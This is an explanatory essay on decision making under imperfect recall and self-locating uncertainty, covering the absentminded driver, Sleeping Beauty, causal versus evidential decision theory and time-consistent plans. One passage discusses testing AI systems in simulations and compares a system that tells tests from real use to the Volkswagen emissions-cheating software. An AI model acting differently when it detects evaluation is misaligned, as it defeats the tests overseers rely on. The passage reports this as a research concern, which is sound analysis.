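# Deciding without knowing which moment or copy you are: imperfect recall, self-locating uncertainty and anthropic decision theory

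## Background: choosing without knowing which moment or copy you are

Most theories of rational choice assume that decision makers know who they are and what time it is, but in some decision problems they don't. A person who will forget today may face the same choice again tomorrow and not know that it is the second time. A computer program that runs in several places at once may have to act without being able to tell which copy it is. Game theorists study such cases as imperfect recall, and philosophers study them as self-locating uncertainty, often using the same examples.

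The game theorist Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but most game theorists ignored imperfect recall for decades afterwards. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) returned to it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, with the example of a driver who cannot keep count of exits.

### The driver and the sleeper

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar planning his trip home along a highway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he is still in the bar. He also has no outside help with counting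 exits, such as a tally on the dashboard. What should he decide in the bar, and when he reaches an exit, does he have a reason to do something else?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is the philosophers' counterpart. In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000), researchers put a volunteer to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that resets her beliefs to what they were just before the experiment began, so a Tuesday waking feels exactly like a Monday one. She knows all this in advance. The problem is how strongly she should believe, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Most answers are one half or one third, and neither side has persuaded the other.

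Elga points out that the problem arises even if the drug doesn't exist, as long as the sleeper believes the researchers have it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the problem its name after learning of similar cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and Piccione and Rubinstein's examples already included a problem with the same structure.

### Uncertainty about the world and about one's place in it

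When Beauty wakes, she does not know how the coin fell, which is an ordinary fact about the world. She also does not know what day it is, which is harder to classify. Suppose the coin fell tails and someone gives her a complete history of the experiment, including the result of the toss and both wakings. She now knows everything an outside observer could write down, but she still does not know whether this waking is the first or the second.

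The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares self-locating uncertainty to having a complete and accurate map but not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. It also retells the philosopher John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however much he learns this way, he does not know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is standing in.

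The driver's ignorance is almost entirely of this second kind. His story contains no coin toss or other chance event. If he has firmly resolved to drive past every exit, he knows how the whole trip will go, but when he reaches an exit he doesn't know how far along he is.

Philosophers use centered worlds to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A *possible world* is one complete way for everything to be, and a *centered world* is a possible world with a marked person and time. When Beauty wakes, she has to divide her belief among three centered worlds: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. The heads case differs from the other two in how the coin fell. The two tails cases belong to the same possible world and differ only in the marked time.

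Both memory loss and copying can leave someone in this position, and Elga discusses both in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his memory-loss case, O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he ought to be unsure whether it is 1:00 or 2:00. Elga argues that O'Leary should not rule out 2:00 just because he remembers no earlier waking. People ought to trust their memories unless they have other beliefs that undermine that trust, and O'Leary is confident that he is in the same state of mind at both times and that his memory misleads him at 2:00.

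While Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him in a duplicate room. In the morning, two people wake with the same memories and experiences, and each has reason to wonder whether he is Al. Neither has forgotten anything, but like O'Leary, Al knows that his state of mind occurs more than once.

Elga's "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" adds a choice. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from an organisation that never lies. The organisation has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the battlestation, and it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. If Dr. Evil can't be sure that he is the original, he has a selfish reason to surrender, because he may be the one facing torture.

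Copying differs from forgetting in that there may be no earlier moment at which to plan. The driver in the bar and Beauty on the evening before the experiment each know exactly who and when they are, and can settle what to do later. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, discusses Nick Bostrom's *incubator*, a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which no such moment exists. A machine creates one person if a coin falls heads and two, in separate and identical rooms, if it falls tails. Because none of these people existed beforehand to make a plan, any plan for them has to be one they would have made.

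The agent in these problems can also be an organisation or a computer program. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell suggested reading the single decision maker as an organisation whose many agents want the same thing and act on simple instructions, but cannot talk to one another. Software fits this reading well. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that many users run at the same time, where no running instance has access to what the others have seen. Some systems forget by design. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical AI that looks for suitable blood donors. People would tell it the truth about their health only if it deleted what it learned about everyone it turned down.

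### Terms for describing the choice

Game theorists describe problems like these with a *decision tree*. It starts from a single point and branches wherever the agent acts or chance intervenes, and every path ends in a payoff. Suppose a coin is tossed and a player who has not seen the result guesses heads or tails. The tree has one chance point followed by two decision points, one after heads and one after tails. The player cannot tell which of the two she is at, so they form an *information set*, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to choose.

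This player has forgotten nothing, since she never knew how the coin fell. Suppose instead that she sees the coin and chooses whether to stop or play on, and that if she plays on, she is made to forget how it fell before she guesses. She is then as ignorant when she guesses as she was in the first game, but this time she has lost information she once had. An agent has *imperfect recall* if at some point it does not remember something it knew or did. A hiker who took the left fork an hour ago and cannot now say whether it was the left or the right also has imperfect recall, because he has forgotten his own act. An agent with *perfect recall* always remembers what it knew and what it did.

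Piccione and Rubinstein define perfect recall using a list for each decision point, which records in order the information sets the agent has passed through on the way there and what it did at each. Perfect recall holds if any two points in the same information set have the same list. In the changed coin game, one list begins with seeing heads and the other with seeing tails, so the condition fails. In 1999 the game theorist Klaus Ritzberger published a result, on which *Conditional Recall* (2025) builds, that breaks perfect recall into three requirements: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have a clear meaning for them.

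The driver fails that last requirement. Both exits lie in one information set, and he reaches the second by way of the first, so he can pass through the same information set twice on one trip without knowing whether he has been there before. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*. It is a special case of imperfect recall, and the changed coin game does not have it, because the player guesses only once however the coin falls. Sleeping Beauty does have it if the coin lands tails, because the Monday waking leads to the Tuesday one. Her single information set also contains the heads waking, which she cannot tell from the others for the more ordinary reason that she has not seen the coin.

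A *pure strategy* fixes one action for each information set, and the agent takes that action whenever it gets there. No pure strategy therefore lets the driver pass the first exit and leave at the second, which is what he wants to do. He could instead randomise. With a *mixed strategy*, he picks one pure strategy at random in the bar and follows it all night. With a *behaviour strategy*, he randomises separately at each exit, so he may drive on at the first and leave at the second.

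The *expected payoff* of an act or strategy is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a coupon costs 0.60 and pays 1 if a fair coin lands tails. Buying it gains 0.40 on tails and loses 0.60 on heads, so the expected payoff is ½ × 0.40 − ½ × 0.60 = −0.10, and one should refuse it. *Credence* is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks the coin is fair has credence ½ in tails. *Self-locating credence* is credence about one's own place in the world, such as O'Leary's credence that it is now 1:00.

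In Elga's version of the story, Beauty only has to form a belief. Armstrong turns it into a decision by letting her buy the same kind of coupon at every waking, for a price x, which pays 1 if the coin fell tails. Armstrong assumes that each unit of money is worth as much to her as the last. The coin is still fair, but if she buys whenever she gets the offer, the number of coupons she buys depends on how it fell. On heads she loses x once, and on tails she gains 1 − x on Monday and again on Tuesday. At the passer-by's price of 0.60, she loses 0.60 once on heads and gains 0.40 twice on tails, and it is no longer obvious what she should do.

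### Causal and evidential decision theory

An agent that may have copies, or other moments just like its current one, also has to decide how much it matters that they will probably choose as it does. In an example from the essay *Can you control the past*, a deterministic AI system wants money for itself and does not care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs. Each can either send a million dollars to the other or take a thousand dollars for itself.

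Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent judges an act by its effects and holds fixed what it does at other moments or in other copies. The AI cannot affect its distant copy. Let p be the AI's credence that the copy sends the money. Sending then has an expected payoff of p × 1,000,000, and taking has an expected payoff of p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking is better by a thousand dollars whatever p is, so the AI takes. The copy reasons the same way, so each ends up with a thousand dollars.

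Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it should expect given that it performs the act, including what the act shows about its other moments or copies. This AI and its copy run the same program on the same inputs, so if one sends, so does the other. The AI can therefore expect a million dollars if it sends and a thousand if it takes. It sends, and both end up with a million.

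The essay presents the case as a refutation of CDT. Defenders of CDT accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a similar case, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike, and holds that a good decision should aim at good outcomes, not at signs of them. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis, who favoured the causal side, saw such cases as a disagreement between two conceptions of rationality, so we shouldn't expect a better calculation to settle it.

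The cases of Beauty and the driver raise the dispute between CDT and EDT about choices made by a single person. Beauty can be nearly certain that if there is another waking, she makes the same choice there to buy or refuse. Buying on Monday does not cause her to buy on Tuesday, because the drug removes every trace of the first purchase. Under CDT, she therefore ignores the other purchase, while under EDT she counts it. The driver's case is slightly different because driving on at the first exit does cause him to reach the second. CDT accounts for this effect but treats what he will do at the second exit as given.

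### What a solution has to supply

Elga remarks that what Dr. Evil ought to do depends on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values together ought to guide his action. Problems with an earlier planning stage add a third consideration, the plan, which is the natural place to begin once the tree and its information sets are drawn. In the bar, or on the evening before the experiment, the agent still knows where it is in the problem, so it can compare strategies by their expected payoffs using only the ordinary probabilities of coins and other chance events.

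Credences at the moment of choice can depend on the plan, so they come after it. A driver who always leaves at the first opportunity can be sure that any exit he sees is the first, while a driver who never leaves cannot. The agent then needs a rule, such as CDT or EDT, to turn credences into an action, and it can compare what the rule recommends with what it planned. Piccione and Rubinstein found that the two can conflict, because under some ways of reasoning the driver at the exit wants to abandon the plan that was best in the bar. Bets like Beauty's coupon are a further check, because an agent with a bad pairing of credences and rule can predictably lose money. They also raise a question the story leaves open, whether Beauty on Monday counts Tuesday's winnings as her own.

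Armstrong leaves self-locating credence out of these steps and works from the ordinary probabilities of the coin toss, the fact that the copies will decide alike, and what each copy wants.

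## Draw the problem as a decision tree

### From a story to a tree

Beauty's coupon, which costs 0.60 and pays 1 on tails, is a convenient first example. The tree starts at the coin toss, with a branch of probability ½ for each side. The heads branch has one decision point, Monday's waking, where Beauty buys or refuses. No further choices follow, so the modeller writes the payoffs at the ends of the branches, −0.60 for buying and 0 for refusing. On the tails branch, both choices on Monday lead to a Tuesday waking, where she chooses again. The payoffs there are 0.80 if she buys twice, 0.40 if she buys on only one of the days and 0 if she never buys.

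The story has three wakings, but the tree has four decision points, because Tuesday after a purchase and Tuesday after a refusal lie on different paths. Beauty cannot tell the four apart, so the modeller puts them in one information set. All points in an information set must offer the same actions. If researchers offered her a third option on Tuesdays, she would know from the options what day it was.

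By now the modeller has made several assumptions that the story doesn't specify. Adding Tuesday's winnings to Monday's assumes that Beauty cares about both equally. Putting the Tuesday node that follows a purchase in the common information set assumes that she won't find Monday's coupon in her pocket. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such reminders for every agent, not only the driver, so they don't have to consider how much a better memory is worth.

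They also point out that the same tree, with the same information set, can describe drivers with very different memories. A driver may not know that he is at the 17th exit because he has forgotten the 16th, or because he remembers every exit perfectly but cannot work out which one this is.

### Perfect recall and three ways to lose it

Piccione and Rubinstein use exp(h), short for "experience", to denote the agent's record at a decision point h. The record lists the agent's past information sets and actions, and ends with the information set that contains h. A decision problem has perfect recall if exp(h) = exp(h′) for any two points h and h′ in the same information set.

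The record leaves out chance moves and other people's moves, but if the agent observes one, the record includes the different information set the agent enters as a result. Beauty's recall is imperfect because her record differs between Monday and Tuesday, although both days belong to the same information set, I. On Monday her record is (I) however the coin fell, and on Tuesday it is (I, buy, I) or (I, refuse, I).

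Piccione and Rubinstein use three examples to distinguish the main kinds of forgetting. In each, two different records end in the same information set.

| What the agent has lost | Example | Two records that end in the same information set |
|---|---|---|
| Information it had | An agent sees how a coin fell, plays on, and must then guess how it fell | (saw heads, play on, guess) and (saw tails, play on, guess) |
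| Its own earlier move | An agent picks a side, forgets which, and picks again | (first pick, left, second pick) and (first pick, right, second pick) |
| Whether it has been here before | The driver at an exit | (exit) and (exit, drive on, exit) |

One problem can involve more than one kind. On Tuesday Beauty has forgotten both that she woke on Monday and whether she bought.

The last row is absentmindedness, which perfect recall rules out, as *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) notes. If a path visited the same information set twice, the later record would contain the whole earlier record plus at least one more action and one more information set, so the two records could not be equal.

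### Kuhn's theorem and the matching game

Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall, for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives each ending the same probability whatever the other players do, and vice versa.

A player can turn a behaviour strategy into a mixed one by running the lottery for every information set in advance and writing down the results. The list is a pure strategy, so choosing it at random this way is a mixed strategy. This works as long as no path passes through the same information set twice.

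Going the other way requires more memory. At an information set I, the player sets aside every pure strategy whose earlier moves would have prevented reaching I, then gives each action the probability with which the remaining strategies prescribe it. With perfect recall, the player has made the same earlier moves on the way to every point in I, so the same strategies remain at all of them and a single lottery is enough. Without perfect recall, different strategies may remain at different points, so a single lottery may not be enough.

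A small matching game shows what a player can lose by forgetting. The player secretly picks L or R, forgets which, and then picks l or r. An opponent who has seen neither pick guesses left or right. The player wins 1 if the two picks match and the opponent guesses the wrong side, and otherwise gets 0.

Suppose the player uses a mixed strategy that draws the plan (L, l) or the plan (R, r) with probability ½ each. The two picks always match, and either guess is wrong half the time, so the player wins ½ on average whatever the opponent does. No strategy can guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses with a fair coin is wrong half the time.

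Now suppose the player uses a behaviour strategy, picking L with probability p and later l with probability q. The two lotteries are independent because the player does not remember the first pick when making the second. If the opponent guesses right, the player wins only with L and l, which has probability pq. If the opponent guesses left, the player wins only with R and r, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The player is guaranteed only the smaller of these probabilities. Their product, p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), is at most 1/16 because neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed ¼. The smaller probability is therefore at most ¼, which the player achieves by setting p = q = ½.

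Kuhn's construction fails here at the second pick. After L only the plan (L, l) remains, so the player should pick l for certain, and after R, r. But both points lie in one information set, where a behaviour strategy has only one lottery.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this game as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again just before the kick. The paper uses the game to show that an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, may not exist in behaviour strategies. In the matching game, if both players toss fair coins at every choice, the player wins ¼ on average and could win ½ by always choosing L and then l, but the opponent would then always guess left.

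They leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because carrying out a plan drawn at random beforehand would amount to a form of memory. That objection is fair when the player is one forgetful person, since remembering that you drew the left-hand plan is in effect remembering that you picked left. The objection has less force for a team. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, treated a pair of bridge partners as one forgetful player. Two partners can toss a coin together before the game and both remember the result, even if neither later sees what the other does.

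The theorem fails in the other direction for the driver, because some of his behaviour strategies have no equivalent mixed strategy. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) explains that every behaviour strategy still has one as long as there is no absentmindedness. The driver's list of lottery results has a single entry for both exits, so he makes the same choice at both and never gets home. Randomising afresh at each exit sometimes takes him home, which is why it can raise his expected payoff.

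In games with absentmindedness, an agent may need to draw a behaviour strategy at random before the game and then randomise as that strategy prescribes at each information set. Isbell introduced these combined strategies in 1957, with an example of a game that has no equilibrium in mixed strategies or in behaviour strategies.

### Redrawing the driver's tree

Battigalli notes that Kuhn, and later Reinhard Selten, excluded absentmindedness from the definition of a game in tree form. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls this ban the "Heraclitus property", after the philosopher who held that nobody steps into the same river twice. The same work acknowledges that the driver's story is not contradictory in itself, so anyone who keeps the ban needs another way to draw the story.

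In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa argued that decision problems "can and should be formulated" so that no information set has more than one decision point on any path, and that the paradox comes from breaking this rule. His tree replaces the driver with two selves, A and B. A chance move selects which of them acts at the first exit, each with probability ½. The other acts at the second exit if the car gets that far, and both receive the trip's final payoff. Each self has one information set with two points, one where it acts first and one where it acts second. These points are on different branches of the chance move, so no path passes through the same information set twice.

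Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B drive on. If A acts first, the expected payoff is 4a(1 − b) + ab, because the trip is worth 4 if A drives on and B leaves, and 1 if both drive on. If B acts first, it is 4b(1 − a) + ab. The average payoff is 2a + 2b − 3ab. Each self takes the other's probability as fixed. Raising a changes the average payoff at a rate of 2 − 3b, so A gains by driving on more often if b is below ⅔ and by leaving more often if b is above ⅔. The same holds for B. In the only equilibrium where both selves behave alike, each therefore drives on with probability ⅔, which is also the driver's best randomised plan in the original tree.

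The redrawing removes repeated visits, so the usual game theory rules for updating beliefs and checking an equilibrium apply unchanged. But it also allows a plan that the driver cannot follow, in which A always drives on and B always leaves. Neither gains by changing, and the expected payoff is 2, because half the time A is first and the trip ends at home, and half the time B is first and it ends in the disastrous area. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that no strategy in the original problem achieves 2. To follow this plan, the driver would have to know at each exit whether he was A or B.

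Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, ran Gilboa's version as an experiment because they thought standard methods could not make subjects absentminded. Deck and Sarangi (2006) describe the experiment in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. Two people received the same payoff, and neither knew which exit was theirs. When the experimenters kept changing the pairs, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both act alike. When the same two people played together repeatedly, they settled into one leaving and the other staying. Real partners with a shared history can thus take different roles, which the driver cannot do because he can't tell the exits apart. Deck and Sarangi add that, unlike the lone driver, a subject in such a pair is also gambling with someone else's money.

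Piccione and Rubinstein also object that Gilboa's tree settles by definition the disputed question of whether a driver considering leaving at one exit may suppose that he would do the same at the other. The tree treats him as two independent selves, so he may not. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt, too, that anyone in the driver's position would think of himself as two selves, each equally likely to act first.

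Gilboa's tree almost literally describes identical copies of a program when a random process decides which copy runs first. Even then, the modeller has to add the requirement that both copies use the same strategy, which the single information set in the original tree already imposed.

### Remembering a change of plan

Piccione and Rubinstein point out in their reply that a decision tree does not show whether the agent can choose when to decide, whether there is a planning stage, whether the agent can change its strategy partway (and, if so, change it again), or whether it has a way to randomise. These details can affect what a rational agent does if it has imperfect recall, but not if it has perfect recall.

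Their example of lost information shows why changing plans is troublesome. A chance move goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. The agent can then stop and take 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets the direction and has to guess it. After a left move, guessing left gives 3 and guessing right gives −6. After a right move, guessing right gives 4 and guessing left gives −2. The best plan is to stop after left, continue after right, and guess right, which averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3.

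Suppose the chance move goes left. The agent can see that continuing and guessing left would yield 3, while stopping yields only 2, so it seems to have a reason to drop the plan. That reason holds only if the agent will remember the change when it guesses. If it remembers only the original plan, it will guess right and lose 6.

Battigalli finds it hard to see how the agent could change what it will do later if it won't notice then that it has left the plan. An agent who reaches the guess and has seen no departure from the plan will assume there was none. If the agent can alter those later beliefs, the modeller should draw that option in the tree, which makes it a different problem. Battigalli makes the same point with a team. If a partner who knows only the original plan makes the guess, continuing after a left move will convince that partner that the move was to the right.

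Piccione and Rubinstein reply with an analogy. An officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send an order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember what it led them to decide. This is plausible, but Battigalli's point about how to draw the tree still holds. An artillery officer with an order to fire is in a different situation from one without, so a tree that includes the order needs two information sets where the original has one.

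The computer scientist Joseph Halpern argued in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) that if an agent always knows which strategy it is using and is free to switch, the information sets no longer describe what it knows. In the guessing example, the agent would use a different strategy at each of the two guessing points, so it could tell them apart, although the tree puts them in one set. Halpern proposed a richer model that explicitly represents what the agent knows about its own strategy.

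This gap matters even if nobody changes plans. Halpern and Pass alter the payoffs so that a correct guess pays 3 and a wrong one −6 on either side. Two plans now tie for best, each averaging 2.5. The agent can stop after left, continue after right and guess right, or it can stop after right, continue after left and guess left. An agent that forgets which plan it chose cannot work it out from the tree, because both plans have the same average payoff. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop on both sides and accept 2.

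Halpern and Pass then add the change of plan to the tree. Before each of the agent's moves, they insert a chance move that lets the agent reconsider with a small probability ε, at most once per run. Because the agent remembers its new strategy, they put the points after a reconsideration in separate information sets. In the guessing example, an agent that reconsiders after a left move continues and guesses left, while an agent that doesn't get to reconsider stops. The best plan made at the start includes both instructions and has an average payoff of 3 + ε/2, so the agent has no reason to change it later. To model an agent that reconsiders but forgets having done so, they put the later points back into the original sets. The assumptions about memory are explicit in both versions, so a reader can check them against the story.

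### Modelling mistakes that change the answer

Some modelling errors come from convenient technical assumptions. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers only games in which, roughly, every player knows how many moves have been made. This assumption is harmless for many card games, but it rules out absentmindedness, because a player who can count moves can tell an earlier point on a path from a later one. A modeller who applied it to the absentminded driver would give each exit its own information set, and the driver would then get home every time, for a payoff of 4.

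A modeller can also put points in one information set that the agent can in fact tell apart. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde and colleagues discuss tests that place an AI system in a simulated environment to see how it would behave once released. Such a test depends on the simulated and real situations being in one information set, and on the system not remembering whether it has already been in a simulation. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected when a test was under way. A tree that put the test bench and the road in one information set would have wrongly predicted how those cars behaved.

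If the agent chooses to forget, that choice belongs in the tree as a move. *Conditional Recall* does this with an imaginary pill that merges information sets the player could otherwise tell apart. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it happen. Whether they see it can decide the outcome. For example, a seller can safely show a buyer a secret before the sale after seeing the buyer take the pill, because the buyer will forget the secret if they fail to agree. Without seeing this, the seller would not know that the secret was safe.

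Some stories cannot be represented with information sets. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who would recognise the first exit if he were there, but who at the second exit does not know which of the two he has reached. If the two exits are in one information set, he knows too little at the first exit, because he cannot tell it from the second. If they are in separate sets, he knows too much at the second exit, because he can tell that it is not the first. The driver could infer from his own doubt that he is at the second exit, so the story describes someone who forgets and also fails to draw that inference. Piccione and Rubinstein think that such cases need a new kind of model.

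## Find the best plan and check it at the moment of action

### The plan made in the bar

The ordinary driver's problem fits easily into a decision tree, which he can use in the bar to compare plans. Always leaving earns 0 and always driving on earns 1, so both fixed plans are poor.

Suppose he randomises instead, driving on with probability p at every exit he reaches. He gets home if he drives on at the first exit and leaves at the second, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². The derivative, 4 − 6p, is positive when p is below ⅔ and negative when it is above, so the best plan is to drive on with probability ⅔, which is worth 4/3. On 90 trips he can expect to reach the disastrous area 30 times, home 20 times and the motel 40 times.

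He gains from randomising only because he is absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, prove that in a one-person problem without absentmindedness, some fixed plan does at least as well as any randomised one. If a trip passes through an information set at most once, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the actions there, so it can't exceed the payoff from the best action. The driver can pass through his information set twice, so his expected payoff contains p² and can be highest at a p between 0 and 1.

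### Second thoughts at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein first set out the paradox for a driver who does not randomise. He plans to drive on at every exit. When he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Driving on will bring him to the motel, worth 1, while leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to drop his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. If he then reflects that he would also have left at any earlier exit, he concludes that he must be at the first one, where he ought to drive on, and the reasoning starts again.

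Two principles conflict here. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan has no reason to review it unless they get new information or their preferences change. The second is that a person should maximise their expected payoff at every moment, given what they then believe.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. On the driver's 90 trips he reaches the first exit 90 times and the second 60 times, so 90 of his 150 exit visits are to the first. If his beliefs match these frequencies, he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. For any p this probability is 1/(1 + p), because he reaches the second exit p times as often as the first.

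Now he reconsiders, and looks for the best probability q of driving on for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives

8/5 + (6/5)q − (9/5)q²,

which is greatest at q = ⅓, where it equals 9/5. Keeping to the plan, with q = ⅔, gives only 8/5. So he wants to drive on half as often as he planned to.

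But a driver who had been driving on with probability ⅓ would also want to change, because he would give ¾ to being at the first exit, and with that belief he would prefer ½. In general, a driver who has been driving on with probability p wants to switch to (4 − 3p)/6. The two are equal only at p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein call the only time-consistent strategy because it is the only one he has no reason to change at an exit. Judged from the bar, though, its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best plan.

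Their definition assumes that when the driver reconsiders, he can bind himself for the rest of the trip. They admit this is naive if he knows he will be able to reconsider again.

### Controlling one exit at a time

The journal that published the paradox in 1997 printed a set of replies with it. The most confident was *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), in which Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that there is no paradox or inconsistency. They observe that a driver at an exit can determine what he does there but has no control over the exit "where he isn't", and that he knows the same reasoning is right at both exits.

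Suppose that he expects to drive on with probability c at the other exit, and has to choose a probability b for this one. He gives 1/(1 + c) to being at the first exit and c/(1 + c) to being at the second. If he is at the first and drives on, he can expect 4(1 − c) + c, or 4 − 3c, so his choice is worth b(4 − 3c). If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3b. The weighted total is

(4b − 6bc + 4c)/(1 + c).

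Raising b changes this at a rate of (4 − 6c)/(1 + c). If c is below ⅔, he should drive on for certain, but by the second observation he would then do the same at the other exit, making c equal to 1. If c is above ⅔, he should leave for certain, making c equal to 0. The two observations are therefore consistent only when c = ⅔. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan he made in the bar.

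The rates of change of the driver's payoff at the exit and of the plan's value in the bar have the same numerator, 4 − 6c. Both rates are therefore zero at the best plan, so he has no reason to depart from it at the exit. The same holds for best plans in general, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original paper, crediting conversations with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. They call the test modified multiself consistency, because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self who takes the other's behaviour as settled. The general result requires the usual kind of information sets, which divide the decision points into separate groups. Board drops that requirement in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test.

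The driver still values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, two of the 1997 contributors, called this the expectation paradox. In the bar, he would consider 4/3 a fair offer to give up the trip, but once on the road he would refuse it.

The difference comes from averaging over visits to exits instead of over trips. The 90 trips earn 20 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 120 in total, or 4/3 per trip. But every trip that ends at home or at the motel reaches two exits, while every trip to the disastrous area reaches one. If the driver writes down at each exit what the trip will eventually earn, each trip that ends at home or at the motel gets two entries. The entries add up to 240 over 150 visits, an average of 8/5.

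In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) separate this effect from any question of planning. A car leaves the highway with probability ½ at each of two exits, and a passenger who can't tell the exits apart has no control over the car. At the start, the probability of reaching the end of the highway is ¼. At an exit the passenger should put it at ⅓, although the car was certain to reach an exit. A $30 ticket that pays $100 at the end of the highway therefore loses $5 on average when assessed at the start and gains $3.33 when assessed at an exit. The passenger's decisions are still consistent, because someone planning in advance would also choose to buy at each exit and not at the start. Buying at exits means holding two tickets whenever the car reaches the end. So a change in probability during the trip, even without news, need not be a reason to abandon a plan.

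### Stable plans that are bad

A plan can pass this test and still be a poor one. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and reaching the end of the highway is worth 2. The best plan is always to drive on, which is worth 2. But a driver who always leaves is sure, when he sees an exit, that it is the first. If he drives on just this once, he expects to leave at the next exit and get 0 instead of 1. So he leaves, and his plan passes the test even though it is worth only 1.

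Always driving on is also stable, since a driver following that plan would expect only ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 from leaving. A third stable plan is to drive on with probability ¼. The driver is then at the first exit with probability 4/5, and leaving and driving on are both worth 4/5, so he has no reason to change. Judged from the bar, a plan of driving on with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest, at 7/8, when p = ¼. A driver who knows only that no single change would help him may therefore be following the worst plan available.

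This problem doesn't depend on absentmindedness either. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the agent who forgets which side it picked, picking right both times is best, but picking left both times is also stable, because changing only one pick makes things worse. To get from there to the best plan, the agent has to change both picks together.

Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver's "coordination can take place only before he starts out". In the bar he chooses the best of the stable plans, and he then has no reason to depart from it. This doesn't help the people in Bostrom's incubator, who had no earlier moment to coordinate. Wei Dai, in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver needs a separate test at the exit when he could remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out. An agent that works out the plan again doesn't need a planning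 stage, but it does need a unique best plan or a fixed way of breaking ties. Otherwise it may pick one plan at one exit and another at the next.

Dai also points out that a driver who cannot randomise has a best plan, which is always to drive on, but no stable one. If he expects to drive on at the other exit, he prefers to leave here, and if he expects to leave there, he prefers to drive on here. Aumann and colleagues suggested that this case was not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, because a theory of rational choice has to work with whatever options the agent has, and the agent may not have a coin.

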